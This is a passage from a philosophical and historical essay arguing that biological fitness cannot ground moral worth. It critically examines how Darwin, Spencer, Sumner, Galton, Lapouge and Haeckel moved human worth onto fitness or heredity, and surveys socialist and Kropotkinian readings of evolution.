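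The critic Leslie Stephen, in *Ethics and the Struggle for Existence* (1893), found the prospect of fighting the whole of nature gloomy and feared that humans would lose. *Professor Huxley on Ethics and Cosmic Forces* (1893), a review in The Spectator, agreed that physical nature sets no moral example, but rightly objected that Huxley had not made his own ethical assumptions clear. Huxley wanted society to favour those who are "ethically the best", and his comparison with beauty suggests that he expected people to recognise them by intuition. He showed in his lecture that values do not come from evolution, but said little about their actual source.

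### Why "fittest" cannot name a moral ideal

Huxley, too, noticed that "fittest" sounds like praise. He pointed out that if the northern hemisphere cooled again, the fittest plants might be lichens and microscopic algae. Nobody would call this moral progress, and being the fittest doesn't show that people are morally better either.

The sickle-cell variant is an altered form of a gene for haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. People with one copy, called carriers, are usually healthy and strongly protected against severe malaria, while people with two copies have sickle-cell disease. Where malaria kills many children, carriers are more likely than other people to survive to have children. Where there is no malaria, the protection is useless, but two carriers can still have a child with the disease, so the variant lowers reproductive success on average.

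A carrier who moves from a malarial village to Edinburgh goes from being fitter than her neighbours to being slightly less fit, as far as this trait is concerned. If "fittest" named a moral ideal, the move would have made her a worse or less valuable person. But her character and her claim on other people have not changed, so fitness must measure something other than moral worth.

Moral standards can also depend on circumstances. Generosity may require giving away food in a famine and giving advice in a time of plenty. But the generous person aims at other people's good in both cases, and this is what we admire. What stays constant in fitness is expected reproductive success, which could be a moral standard only if leaving more offspring were itself a moral achievement. The American fertility doctor Donald Cline secretly inseminated patients with his own sperm, and DNA tests have since identified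 more than ninety of his children. He was extraordinarily successful by biological standards, but what he did was seriously wrong.

Fitness does not even support Spencer's ranking of animals. By his own figures, a cod lays a million eggs and two of the young survive to breed, enough to replace a pair. A pair of elephants in a steady population also leaves two breeding adults on average. Elephants may lead fuller lives than cod, but they are no fitter, so Spencer's idea of a higher form of life must have come from something other than natural selection.

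### Later attempts to connect evolution and ethics

In *A Defense of Evolutionary Ethics* (1986), the historian of science Robert J. Richards tried to repair the argument. He proposed that natural selection had given human beings an instinct to act for the good of their community, which he said is what we mean by being moral. He concluded that evolution has made us moral beings and that each of us ought to act accordingly. To cross Hume's gap, he pointed out that we often draw an "ought" from facts about how things work. For example, someone who sees lightning may say that thunder ought to follow.

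But "ought" in the thunder example expresses an expectation, not an obligation, as when we say that the bus ought to have arrived by now. If evolution has given most people an instinct to help, we may expect them to help, but we need something more to blame those who don't. Richards does add something more, since he builds the good of the community into the meaning of "moral". But aggression and greed also evolved, and only his definition excludes them, so the value has again come from outside evolution.

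Richards also gave a stronger reply. Justification in any moral theory has to end somewhere, and the theory's defenders usually support their first principles by pointing to facts, such as what thoughtful people believe after reflection. Richards argued that if Kantians and utilitarians may do this, so may he. He is right that evolutionary ethics is no worse off here than its rivals. But on this reply the reflective judgements justify the principles, and those judgements would have the same authority if we had acquired them by some means other than evolution. The reply also leaves open how much a community may demand of its members, which matters a great deal if the community decides that some of them are a burden on its heredity.

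The biologist Edward O. Wilson suggested in *On Human Nature* (1978) that a future ethics might treat the survival of the common human gene pool as a cardinal value. In *Moral Philosophy as Applied Science* (1986), he and the philosopher Michael Ruse were more sceptical. They argued that there is no objective moral law, and that evolution gave us moral feelings because these made our ancestors cooperate. The feelings work better, they argued, if we believe they reflect such a law. Darwin had imagined a species with human intelligence and the habits of hive bees, in which unmarried females would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. Ruse and Wilson likewise thought that intelligent beings with a different evolutionary history would feel bound by rules that we find disgusting.

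Explaining a belief does not always discredit it. Evolution also explains why we can see trees, and this gives us no reason to doubt that trees exist. Ruse argued elsewhere that the case of trees differs from morality because our ancestors' eyesight was useful only if the trees they saw were really there. He compared moral belief instead to a grieving mother's belief that she hears her dead son at a séance. Once we understand how grief affected her, we no longer need the son's spirit to explain what she heard.

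The philosopher Sharon Street turned this thought into a precise argument in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). She argued against moral realism, which she defined as the view that some things are valuable independently of what anyone thinks or feels about them. Moore held this view. Street started from the claim that natural selection has strongly influenced what people value, and asked how this influence relates to the independent truths about value that realists believe in. The realist can answer in two ways.

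- There is no relation. Then selection has pushed our values in directions that have nothing to do with the truth, and it would be an astonishing coincidence if they had ended up correct. Street compared this to setting out for Bermuda and leaving the course to the wind and tides.
- There is a relation, because ancestors who grasped the truths about value left more offspring. Then the realist is making a scientific claim, and it competes with a simpler one. Parents who felt they had reason to care for their children raised more of them, whether or not any independent truth made the feeling correct.

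Street concluded that value depends on the attitudes of those who value things. People can still make moral mistakes on this view, for instance by holding a value that conflicts with values they care about more.

The philosopher David Enoch replied in 2010 that realists have another way out of Street's dilemma. If survival is at least somewhat good, then creatures that evolved to value what helps them survive will tend to have roughly correct values, even if moral truths did not influence selection. Critics object that Enoch assumes a value judgement to defend our value judgements. He does, but we also rely on our eyes to check whether our eyes are reliable, and it is unclear why morality should meet a higher standard. The dilemma remains difficult for realists to answer, and philosophers still disagree about whether they can.

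The argument that we should doubt our values because they evolved does not support making fitness itself the standard. The value we place on survival and offspring is among the easiest to explain by natural selection, so if an evolutionary origin is a reason for doubt, we should doubt that value first.

### Hanson on cultural drift

The economist Robin Hanson has recently brought adaptation back into the evaluation of values, but he applies it to cultures. He argues that people can test a new tool locally and keep it if it works, but cannot test a shared norm this way because its effects show only when the whole community grows or declines. For most of history, in his view, values changed slowly enough for selection among communities to weed out harmful changes. In the last few centuries values have changed much faster, often because activists won support for new ones within their culture,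 and Hanson sees little reason to expect the winning values to be those that help a culture last. He concludes that modern cultures have probably been drifting into maladaptation, and treats falling birth rates as the main symptom.

Hanson advises being wary of changes in values that nobody has tested. He does not defend struggle, and he does not propose leaving weaker people to die or ranking people by their heredity. He calls a change in values "drift" if it makes a culture less likely to last, even if people who held the earlier values and better-informed critics would both approve of the change.

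The factual part of the argument is plausible but hard to check. Cultures copy values from one another, so a value can spread without helping the people who hold it to have children. There are also few independent cultures to compare, and we can't tell from a low birth rate over a few generations what will happen over ten.

Hanson favours adaptiveness as a standard partly because it does not depend on the values of any particular culture. But the same is true of building height, and nobody thinks that cultures with taller buildings are better. Past selection explains which cultures exist today, but that does not give anyone a reason to pursue adaptiveness. Someone who does not want children, and does not mind whether copies of their genes survive, has no reason to care that their way of life is maladaptive.

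Most people, however, care about something that could disappear with their culture. Someone who values religious tolerance has a reason to worry if tolerant societies are shrinking, because eventually nobody may be left to practise it. So even people who place no value on adaptiveness have a reason to take Hanson's evidence seriously. But this reason for preserving tolerant societies would no longer apply if they could survive only by giving up tolerance.

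## The authors' own texts: how worth was moved onto fitness

No fact about evolution yields a value by itself, so anyone who based human worth on fitness had to add a value from elsewhere, usually one they already held. Darwin had the same facts but used an older value to resist basing worth on fitness.

### Darwin's refusal to withdraw aid

Darwin made his harshest remark about race in a private letter rejecting Lyell's "creative power". Lyell had written to him on 4 October 1859, imagining the elephant replacing the marsupial, "the Negro" replacing the elephant and the white man replacing "the Negro". Darwin replied on 11 October that selection alone could raise intelligence, because the cleverest members of a species would tend to leave more offspring. He believed this was happening among human races in his own day, "the less intellectual races being exterminated".

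Darwin offered this as a fact supporting his theory, with neither approval nor regret. He did not derive the ranking of races from natural selection, since Lyell used the same ranking while still defending creation. The remark is poor biology, because European settlers took land with guns and brought diseases that were new to the people they met, and neither is a test of the victims' intellect. In his journal of the *Beagle* voyage (1839), Darwin had described a war of extermination against the indigenous people of the Argentine plains and asked who would believe that such atrocities could happen in a Christian, civilised country.

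In *The Descent of Man*, as Radick notes, Darwin predicted that the civilised races would almost certainly exterminate and replace the "savage" ones. He also argued that sympathy should extend to people of all nations and races. He did not connect the two statements, or say what Europeans owed to the peoples he expected to disappear.

Darwin was much clearer about the sick and the poor at home. In *The Descent of Man* he described a fear he took mainly from Wallace, Galton and the essayist W. R. Greg. He argued that civilised people build asylums, pass poor laws and vaccinate, so the weak survive and have children, and that anyone who has bred livestock will know this must be "highly injurious to the race of man".

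Greg's illustration, which Darwin quoted, was a country that starts with a thousand Saxons and a thousand Celts. The careless Irishman marries early and the frugal Scot marries late, and after a dozen generations five-sixths of the population are Celts, while the Saxon sixth has five-sixths of the property and the intellect. A small difference is enough for this. If the Celts multiply *k* times as fast as the Saxons in each generation, then

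*k*¹² = 5, so *k* ≈ 1.14.

To prevail in Greg's story, Celtic parents need to raise only about 14% more children than Saxon parents. The Celts are therefore fitter by the biological definition. Greg complained that they would prevail because of their faults, so he must have been judging them by thrift and self-respect rather than by fitness. Everyone who feared that the wrong people were multiplying needed a standard of worth other than reproductive success, because if worth were reproductive success, the people who multiplied could not be the wrong ones.

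Darwin stated the fear strongly but refused to act on it. He wrote that sympathy for the helpless grew out of the social instincts, and that we could not suppress it "without deterioration in the noblest part of our nature", presumably the moral sense, which he called the noblest human attribute elsewhere in the book. He argued that a surgeon may harden himself during an operation because he is acting for the patient's good, but that deliberately neglecting the weak would do "a certain and great present evil" for a benefit that might never arrive. He concluded that we must bear "without complaining" the bad effects of the weak having children.

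Darwin's comparison with a surgeon shows what he thought was wrong with neglecting the weak. A surgeon's patient benefits from the operation, whereas a government that let paupers die would be harming them for the sake of other people's descendants. For the second edition (1874), Darwin changed his description of the evil of neglect from "certain and great" to "overwhelming". He also removed "without complaining" from his statement that we must bear the bad effects of the weak surviving and having children. This leaves people freer to worry about those effects but gives them no more reason to withdraw help.

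One passage fits this reading badly. Earlier in the *Descent*, Darwin defined the general good as the means of rearing as many individuals as possible "in full vigour and health", and suggested making it the test of morality if this proved practicable. That comes close to redefining worth as fitness. By such a test, keeping an incurable patient alive in an asylum achieves nothing, and any children she has may make things worse. But Darwin did not apply the test when he discussed asylums. He argued from sympathy and from the evil of neglect, and in the same chapter he called the Golden Rule the foundation-stone of morality. He decided the question by the older value and thought the damage to heredity should be accepted.

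Darwin did not think common descent lowered human beings. He traced their ancestry back to something like the larva of a sea squirt, yet within about a page of doing so he called man "the wonder and glory of the Universe". He also told his readers they need not feel ashamed of their pedigree.

Darwin's defence of aid to the weak had limits. He defended it partly for the sake of the helpers, whose characters would suffer if they stopped helping. He still called some members of society inferior, and hoped that the weak in body or mind would choose not to marry. He also wanted open competition, so that the ablest could raise the most children. But he proposed no compulsion, and he thought the people who did worst in the competition should still be helped.

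### Spencer and the kindness of hardship

Spencer had considered poor relief twenty years earlier and reached the opposite conclusion. In *Social Statics*, which attracted little attention in 1851, he argued that God wills human happiness, that people become happy by exercising their faculties, and that everyone therefore has a right to do so as long as they respect the same freedom in others. He had already argued in 1842 and 1843, in letters to *The Nonconformist*, a newspaper for Protestant dissenters, that the state should not relieve the poor.

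His main claim about nature, which was Lamarck's, was that children inherit what their parents gain by effort. He expected such gains in character to build up until nobody needed a government. He regarded evil as a mismatch between people and their circumstances, which adaptation would eventually remove.

In Lamarck's theory, parents pass on improvements they gain through effort, so hardship can benefit most of the people who go through it, as well as their children. Spencer could therefore present hunger as a kind of schooling for most people while admitting that it would kill the rest.

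Herbert Spencer admitted that it seems hard that a sick labourer should suffer because he cannot compete, or that widows and orphans should have to struggle for life or death. But he thought these hardships looked beneficent if one considered the interests of humanity as a whole. He called starvation among the idle, and the strong shouldering aside the weak, "the decrees of a large, far-seeing benevolence".

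In 1851, Spencer drew values from nature by assuming that a benevolent power had decreed the struggle for survival, so that its casualties served a purpose and poor relief interfered with a plan. His case for letting the weak die relied on the belief that nature had a purpose, so the loss of that belief cannot explain why he made that case. He later dropped most of the theology but kept opposing state relief, as one would expect if the theology had never been his real reason.

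Spencer still valued happiness and equal freedom, but he now gave the most weight to the happiness of future people. He accepted the suffering of the pauper of 1851 as necessary for a peaceful society that the pauper would not live to see. Someone could make this trade between present and future people without thinking that fitness is good in itself. Spencer also approved of private charity given out of sympathy, provided that the giver thought about the results.

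According to Radick, Herbert Spencer's early politics included opposition to empire and support for the equal rights of women and children. A textbook that reprints part of his *Social Statics* describes those politics poorly when it introduces him as an early champion of a doctrine used to "demonstrate" northern European superiority. *Social Statics* is harsh about people who cannot support themselves, whatever their ancestry.

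### Sumner on liberty and inequality

William Graham Sumner was an Episcopal minister before he became a professor at Yale. He later recalled that he had formed his ideas about capital, labour and trade as a boy, from Harriet Martineau's stories about political economy. In *On Liberty, Society, and Politics*, a modern edition of his essays, the earliest piece under the heading "Preacher" is "Individualism", from 1871.

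Sumner's *The Challenge of Facts*, an essay from about the 1880s, starts from the premise that nature gives people almost nothing without labour. Tools make labour far more productive, but someone has to save food and clothing to live on while making them. Land is limited, so as the population grows, people compete harder for what it yields. If the law leaves them free to compete and lets them keep what they produce, the industrious and thrifty will end up with more. Sumner concluded that a society must choose between "liberty, inequality, survival of the fittest" and "not-liberty, equality, survival of the unfittest".

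The value in Sumner's argument is that people should enjoy the fruit of their own labour and self-denial. He said that the human race had recognised this idea of justice from the earliest times, so he did not owe it to Darwin. He appealed to nature to support his claim that free competition would satisfy it. Nature, he argued, is neutral and rewards whoever attacks it most energetically, so under liberty people receive "just in proportion to their works".

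He contradicted this in the same essay. Everyone in a civilised country, he wrote, gains enormously from steam transport, the telegraph and inherited skill, "for which he pays nothing". The son of wise parents starts well ahead of the son of foolish ones. In 1878 Sumner had put this more strongly, writing that in a crowded society the father fixes the son's starting point in health, talent, training and capital. And his list of the victims of poverty includes not only people who gave way to vice but also people who inherited disease or grew up in ignorance, who did nothing to bring their misery on themselves.

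The double meaning of "fittest" makes the contradiction hard to see. In the biological sense, people who raise large families in a society with a poor law are fit for that society. So when Sumner wrote of the "survival of the unfittest", he must have meant that the undeserving would survive.

Sumner also rejected natural rights. If people are born with a right to subsistence, he argued, someone else must spend his own energy keeping them alive. This is a fair challenge to anyone who announces rights without saying who must honour them, but it is not a reason for a society to refuse to fund relief through taxation. In *A Defense of Laissez-Faire* (1883), Sumner described "the weak" as the people through whom society's productive forces go to waste.

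The philosopher Matt Zwolinski, in *William Graham Sumner Part 2*, thinks critics have misread Sumner. Sumner wrote that rattlesnakes may survive where horses perish, which does not make a rattlesnake the better animal. On Zwolinski's reading, Sumner saw the survival of the fittest as a constraint on every society, including socialist ones, and never as a goal. Zwolinski adds that Sumner attacked rich men who bought legislation, and opposed American imperialism because it rested on the belief that other peoples were unfit for liberty.

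Sumner's rattlesnake example explains fitness well, and his hostility to privilege was real, but he did not keep to the descriptive meaning of fitness. In *The Challenge of Facts* he recommended liberty and the survival of the fittest, and treated the fittest as the best. He wrote that the two carry society forward and favour "all its best members", while the alternative favours the worst.

On the whole, Sumner kept an old value and gave it a new justification. Like the political economists, he admired the hard-working, prudent man, and he argued from the struggle for existence that such a man should keep what he had. He thought the losers were entitled to the equal protection of the law but to nothing more, even if they were blameless.

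### Galton's new duty

Galton is the strongest candidate for a real change of values. He wrote to Darwin on 9 December 1859, about two weeks after the *Origin* appeared, that he felt initiated into "an entirely new province of knowledge", but he did not mention religion. Ten years later, in a letter of 24 December 1869, he thanked Darwin for freeing him from superstition. He recalled that the old arguments from design had made him wretched because he felt they were worthless but could not prove it, and he called the *Origin* "a real crisis in my life".

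Darwin had written to Galton the previous day to praise his new book, *Hereditary Genius*. He called himself a convert, since he had always held that people, except for fools, differ little in intellect. Galton was therefore describing events from ten years earlier to a man he revered and who was delighted with his book. He may have made the crisis sound tidier than it was, but there is no good reason to doubt that it happened.

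Galton's contempt for some other people predated Darwin's *Origin*. In an 1853 book about his travels in south-west Africa, he compared an African man struggling with a sum to his spaniel trying to keep track of her puppies, and thought the comparison did the man little credit. He wrote in his memoirs that the *Origin* had encouraged him to pursue questions about heredity and the improvement of the human race that had long interested him. So he did not get his ranking of people from Darwin's book, and perhaps not his interest in heredity either.

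Galton did acquire a duty after 1859. In *Hereditary Talent and Character* (1865), he imagined a country that examined young men and women for every important quality of mind and body and paid the best of them to marry each other. In the same essay, he suggested that people feel sinful because their moral standards have risen faster than their inherited nature, not because mankind fell from a higher state. This is reinterpretation in the strict sense, since he kept the religious idea of original sin and restated it in evolutionary terms.

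By 1873 Galton was proposing a register of gifted families, who would come to see themselves as a separate class and marry among themselves. He expected them to treat other people kindly as long as those people stayed celibate. But he thought that inferior people who went on having children might one day be regarded as enemies of the state who had "forfeited all claims to kindness". In his reply of 4 January 1873, Darwin called the aim grand, but he thought the plan utopian and doubted that Galton had explained how the registered families would stay "pure or superior".

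Like his cousin Galton, Darwin hoped that the weak would not marry, but he did not make kindness depend on it. Galton had come to make a person's claim to kindness conditional on their effect on the next generation. People he judged to have the poorest heredity no longer counted as much as anyone else, so in practice he had moved human worth onto hereditary quality.

In *Inquiries into Human Faculty* (1883), Galton claimed that evolution had religious significance and imposed a new duty to further it, especially in the human race. He said this duty would operate alongside the old ones, not against them. But elsewhere in the book he dismissed the common feeling against the gradual extinction of an "inferior race" as mostly unreasonable, provided the extinction came about through differences in marriage and birth rather than killing. He also wrote of furthering "the ends of evolution", as though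 evolution had aims that people could help achieve, even though he had earlier thanked Darwin for ridding him of the idea of design.

In a 1901 lecture, Galton put a monetary value on the differences between people. The statistician William Farr had valued a baby born to an Essex labourer at five pounds, by subtracting the cost of maintaining the child from what he would later earn. Galton told his audience that, on the same principle, a baby of the highest class would be worth thousands. Kant's distinction between price and dignity rules out this kind of calculation, and Bentham would have rejected it too, because a baby's capacity to suffer does not depend on what he will earn.

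Galton justified eugenics most fully in *Eugenics: Its Definition, Scope, and Aims*, which he read to the Sociological Society in London in 1904. He asked his audience to imagine the animals in a zoo debating morals. Fierce and gentle animals would never agree on what makes a good character, but all would agree that it is better to be healthy than sick, vigorous than weak, and a good specimen of one's kind than a bad one. He concluded that eugenics could leave most moral questions aside and still have a clear aim. He wanted it to enter the national conscience "like a new religion", and argued that people could do "providently, quickly, and kindly" what nature does blindly and ruthlessly.

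Galton's zoo argument starts from the true premise that almost everyone would rather be healthy than sick. This preference concerns what is good for an individual, and it is why we build hospitals. Galton needed a different claim, that the world is better for having healthy people in it, so society should produce more of them and fewer of the others. A sick animal in his zoo might well want to be healthy without agreeing that it should have no young.

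"A good specimen of its kind" is also an odd phrase for a Darwinian to use. On the older view, a creator had a pattern in mind for each species, and an individual could fall short of it. If species are only populations that vary and change, there is no such pattern, and someone has to choose which variations to prefer. Galton chose health, energy, ability, manliness and courtesy, qualities a Victorian gentleman would have admired without knowing any biology.

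Galton's list did not include reproductive success, and it could not have, since he complained that the wrong people were having too many children. He also ranked the ancient Athenians above any other people in natural ability, although they had failed by the standard of natural selection. Darwin accepted the ranking and had to explain in the *Descent* why they had not filled the whole of Europe.

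His case is therefore mixed. He admired much the same people before and after 1859, and he had little interest in fitness as biologists define it. But he also came to believe in a duty to breed a better race, which his low opinion of other people did not require, and this duty took the place of religion in his life. The theory changed what he thought people owed to one another, especially in the case of those he already looked down on.

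### Lapouge and Haeckel

Unlike Galton, who claimed that his new duty would leave the old ones in place, Georges Vacher de Lapouge wanted to replace liberty, equality and fraternity with determinism, inequality and selection. Lapouge, a French lawyer and librarian who taught anthropology at Montpellier, compared French skulls from different centuries. He concluded, as Radick recounts, that selection had once made the aristocracy superior, and that the nation was degenerating because the Revolution had relaxed selection.

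Lapouge explicitly rejected the earlier value, human rights. He had once been active in socialist politics, so he had probably felt some of its appeal. In *L'Aryen* (1899), he argued that once man loses his special position as a being made in God's image, he has no more rights than any other mammal, and that the idea of a right is a fiction because only forces exist.

Lapouge argues more directly than the other authors that human worth falls with the belief that humans were made in God's image. His argument fails for two reasons. Losing one reason for human rights does not show that there are no others, and Kant and Bentham gave reasons that did not mention God's image. And if only forces exist, as he claimed, then nobody ought to do anything, including breed from the long-headed "Aryans" he thought superior. He could not consistently claim both that human worth had disappeared and that it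 now belonged to a certain heredity.

Lapouge's slogan also replaces ideals with claims of fact. The revolutionaries of 1789 declared men equal in rights, which is compatible with men differing in talent. Even if his skull measurements had shown what he thought they did, they would have given no reason to abandon equality before the law. They might have been a reason to secure it, since people whose neighbours regard them as inferior are the most likely to need it.

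Lapouge published the slogan in his preface to a French translation of a lecture by Ernst Haeckel, the zoologist who did most to popularise Darwin in Germany. In 1868, Haeckel had praised the ancient Spartans for killing weak infants, which he thought had kept their descendants strong. In *The Wonders of Life* (1904), he argued that the "lower races" were mentally closer to apes and dogs than to civilised Europeans, and that we must therefore value their lives differently.

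Haeckel argued that mental differences between humans and animals are differences of degree. Rachels later used the same premise to argue for better treatment of animals, but Haeckel used it to lower the standing of some humans. His conclusion also depended on the assumption that a higher mind makes a life worth more, and on his racial ranking, for which he had no sound evidence. Neither follows from common descent. Haeckel's standard of worth was mental rank, which, like Galton's standard, is not fitness in the biological sense.

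The table shows what each of the five main authors already valued, what he believed about nature, and how he got from one to the other.

| Author | Earlier value | Claim about nature | Joining step | Resulting value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin | Sympathy for all who suffer | Aid lets hereditary weakness spread | None: a possible future benefit cannot justify a certain evil now | Unchanged: the weak keep their claim to help |
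| Spencer | Happiness and equal freedom, willed by God | Effort improves heredity, and the ill-adapted die | Hardship is part of a benevolent plan | Future happiness outweighs relief for the present poor |
| Sumner | Keeping the fruit of one's labour | People compete for what a limited nature yields | Free competition rewards people as they deserve | The same, with no claim to aid for those who fail |
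| Galton | Christian duty, alongside admiration for talent | Ability and character are mainly hereditary | Good specimens are better to have in the world | Hereditary quality, with kindness conditional on it |
| Lapouge | Liberty, equality and fraternity | Heredity divides people into higher and lower types | Without God's image there are no rights | Selection of the "superior" type |

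## The authors' own texts: rival political readings of the same theory

Haeckel used evolution to argue against socialism as well as to rank human races. After the Paris Commune of 1871, when revolutionaries governed the city for two months, many Germans came to believe that Darwinism led to socialism. According to Radick, Haeckel assured his scientific colleagues in the late 1870s that it did the opposite, because the struggle for existence raises born aristocrats and condemns everyone else to death. The socialists he was answering had found support for their own side in the same theory.

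### Marx, Engels and Ferri

In December 1860, a year after the *Origin* appeared, Karl Marx told his collaborator Friedrich Engels that it contained "the basis in natural history for our view". He told another correspondent that it gave him a scientific basis for the class struggle. Marx and Engels had published the *Communist Manifesto* in 1848, so Marx was taking Darwin's book as support for a position they already held.

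Marx also saw that some of the theory had come from ideas about human society. In 1862 he told Engels that Darwin seemed to have rediscovered English industrial society among the plants and animals, with its division of labour and the economist Thomas Malthus's struggle for existence. Engels went further in an 1875 letter to the Russian socialist Pyotr Lavrov. He complained that people had carried the economists' doctrine of competition from society into nature, then carried it back and claimed to have proved it an eternal law of human society.

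Engels was right that this argument is circular. If naturalists borrow an idea from economics, its appearance in their books is not new evidence about economies. But the source of an idea does not decide whether it is true of nature. The historian Robert M. Young, the subject of the essay *Revolutions in the Head*, argued that Malthus was central to Darwin's discovery, but birds would have eaten Majerus's dark moths even without Malthus's work.

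Darwin was a liberal and wanted nothing to do with socialism. Marx sent him a signed copy of *Das Kapital* in 1873, though the story that he offered to dedicate a volume to Darwin is false. In 1879 Darwin called the supposed connection between socialism and natural selection a "foolish idea".

The Italian criminologist Enrico Ferri defended the connection between Darwinism and socialism in *Socialism and Positive Science* (1894), one of the earliest books to use the term "social Darwinism". He used the term to mean, roughly, that the class struggle continues the progress that the struggle in nature began. He answered Haeckel that socialists think everyone should have the conditions for a decent life, not that people have equal abilities. He also pointed out that in a corrupt society the fittest may be corrupt.

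Ferri was right that winning the struggle for existence does not show that the winners are better, but this weakens his own case. The workers' victory in the class struggle would not show that socialism is better either. He admitted that he was using Darwin and Spencer for a purpose neither of them approved, and Spencer complained about his book to an Italian newspaper.

### Why Russian readers rejected Malthus

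Malthus argued in 1798 that population, if unchecked, grows by multiplication while food grows only by addition. If both start at 1, and every 25 years population doubles while food increases by 1, then after a century population would be 16 and food 5. Hunger, disease and vice would cut the population back long before then. Darwin applied this argument to every species and concluded that individuals must compete.

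*The Darwinian Rhetoric of Science in Petr Kropotkin's Mutual Aid* (Nicolosi, 2020) describes both conservative and radical Russian critics who saw Malthus as a spokesman for heartless individualism, which they contrasted with the peasant commune. Malthus had compared nature to a feast with no place set for the latecomer. The radical exile Alexander Herzen replied that the commune gave everyone a place at the table. When the *Origin* appeared in Russian in 1864, most Russian biologists accepted evolution but doubted that overpopulation and competition within a species drove it.

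The radical writer Nikolai Chernyshevsky argued in *The origin of the theory of the beneficial nature of the struggle* (1888) that the idea that struggle is beneficial began as an excuse for bad institutions. He thought Malthus wrote to defeat William Godwin, who had blamed poverty on England's unjust institutions. If people are poor because they have too many children, no reform can help them, and the government may leave those institutions alone. Chernyshevsky replied that people learn to act imprudently in general under unjust institutions, so better institutions should make them more prudent about having children too.

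His reply is good, and his history helps explain why English conservatives welcomed Malthus. But a bad motive does not make an argument wrong. Accepting Malthus also did not commit anyone to conservative politics, since Wallace relied on him as heavily as Darwin did and became a socialist.

The historian Daniel Todes has suggested that the Russian landscape mattered as well as Russian politics. As Gould (1997) explains in *Kropotkin Was No Crackpot*, Darwin formed his view of nature partly in the tropics, which are crowded with species, while Russian naturalists worked on cold, thinly populated plains where the weather killed animals by the thousand. The zoologist Karl Kessler, dean of St Petersburg University, told a congress of Russian naturalists in January 1880 that mutual aid did more for the progress of a species than mutual struggle. He was not a revolutionary, so his opinion cannot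 be the result of radical politics. But the landscape doesn't explain everything, because the novelist Vladimir Odoevsky attacked Malthus in 1844, before there was any Darwinian biology to dispute.

### Mutual aid in Siberia

Peter Kropotkin, a prince and young army officer, began five years of service in Siberia in 1862. He and a zoologist friend had just read the *Origin* and looked for the fierce competition it had led them to expect. In *Mutual Aid*, Kropotkin (1902) recalled that he hardly ever found it between animals of the same species. He saw snowstorms in late May, sudden frosts in summer and floods that covered areas the size of European countries. He also saw tens of thousands of deer gather from a vast territory to cross the river Amur at its narrowest point before deep snow arrived.

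Kropotkin read Kessler's lecture in 1883 and began to collect evidence. In 1888 Huxley published an essay that compared the animal world to a gladiators' show, and Kropotkin asked the editor of the magazine *The Nineteenth Century* for space to reply. His articles came out between September 1890 and June 1896, and he collected them as a book in 1902.

Kropotkin's argument depends on a distinction between two kinds of struggle. Animals of one species may compete with each other for food, or they may struggle, often together, against cold, hunger and predators. Darwin said he used "struggle for existence" in a broad and metaphorical sense that included both. Kropotkin thought that the second kind was usually more important, that Darwin's followers had forgotten it, and that animals survive it best by helping each other.

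The half-wild horses east of Lake Baikal were one of his examples. The grass under the thin snow could have fed five or ten times as many animals. But the horses grew weak from digging for it, and when ice sealed the ground in early spring, they died in great numbers. Their owner could make the herd grow by putting out a little hay on the icy days. The weather, rather than competition among the horses for food, kept the population down.

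This is good evidence against constant competition for food, but it doesn't show that natural selection among individuals is weak. Pale and dark moths do not fight each other, yet one form can replace the other. In the same way, a horse that digs through snow more efficiently will tend to leave more foals, even if it never competes with another horse for grass.

Kropotkin had already argued that animals come out of a famine so weakened that no progress can start from them. But a horse that survives may well pass on the endurance that saved it without passing on the damage hunger did to it. Kropotkin's argument works better if offspring inherit the changes their parents undergo during life. Nicolosi reports that Kropotkin moved towards this Lamarckian view in later years, partly because mutual aid alone could not explain how new physical traits arise.

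Kropotkin gave many examples of cooperation. A burying beetle that finds a dead mouse too large to bury alone fetches several others to help, although only some of them will lay eggs in it. Ants regurgitate food for any hungry member of their nest. At the Brighton Aquarium in 1882, he watched horseshoe crabs spend more than an hour pushing at one that had fallen on its back beneath an iron bar. He took this for a rescue, though the crabs may only have been trying to get past.

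Kropotkin conceded that nobody could count all the cases of cooperation and conflict. He asked instead which animals do best, and answered that sociable species are the most numerous and the most intelligent. But numbers are a poor measure of how well a species does. Deer outnumber tigers mainly because a tiger has to eat many deer, and that would still be true if tigers hunted in packs.

Gould thinks Kropotkin's main point was basically right, because cooperating is often the best way for an individual to survive and breed. But he faults Kropotkin for sometimes writing as though selection favours whatever benefits a whole species. For selection to favour a helpful tendency, it normally has to benefit the helpers or, as Hamilton later showed, their relatives.

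### From mutual aid to anarchism

Most of *Mutual Aid* is about people. Kropotkin described tribes that share their food, villages that farm land in common, and the guilds and self-governing cities of medieval Europe. In modern life he pointed to trade unions and lifeboat crews. He wrote that when he runs with a bucket of water to a neighbour's burning house, he acts from a wider feeling of solidarity rather than love, since he may not know the neighbour. He thought humans had inherited this feeling from their animal ancestors.

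His case for anarchism runs roughly as follows.

1. Animals and early humans cooperated long before there were states.
2. Modern humans have inherited the tendency to cooperate.
3. So people can live together peacefully without a state.
4. States have weakened or destroyed many of the institutions through which people helped each other.
5. So free associations should replace the state. **(This step needs a value.)**

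The philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued that without a government, people would be at war with one another. If the third step is right, Hobbes was wrong, and anarchists have answered a serious objection. This is a legitimate way to use evolution in politics, because facts about what people can do help show which ideals are realistic. But the evidence falls short of what Kropotkin needs. A village may manage its pasture without a state, but it is uncertain whether a country could run its railways or restrain violent people in the same way.

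Even if it could, someone might prefer to live under a government. Kropotkin preferred freedom because he believed in justice, by which each person treats the rights of others as equal to his own. He said society rests on this sense of justice as well as on solidarity. The deer on the Amur are not evidence for his belief, though it may be right.

Like Spencer, Kropotkin sometimes jumped from what happens in nature to what people should value. He ended his discussion of animals by saying that nature tells us not to compete, and "Therefore combine". Yet he knew that wolves combine to kill cattle and ants combine to destroy other nests. Soldiers in an army also aid one another. If he admired a lifeboat crew more than an army, he was judging both by a standard other than cooperation.

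Kropotkin and Spencer had more in common than their reputations suggest. Both looked forward to a time when people would be peaceful enough to live without government, and both thought evolution supported their views. They disagreed about property and about how hunger affects the poor.

It is unclear from the dates whether Kropotkin's politics or his biology came first. He became an anarchist in 1872, well before he read Kessler but after he had left Siberia. Gould takes this as a sign that the Siberian landscape influenced him before radical politics did. Gould is probably right, although most of what we know about Kropotkin's early impressions comes from accounts he published decades later.

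### Wallace's socialism

Wallace's position was stronger than Kropotkin's in one respect, because he based his politics on standard natural selection. In *Human Selection* (1890), he recalled that Darwin had been gloomy in one of their last conversations because he thought the fittest no longer survived in civilised society. Wallace shared this worry but rejected the usual remedies. The historian Martin Fichman calls the essay Wallace's first public declaration of socialism.

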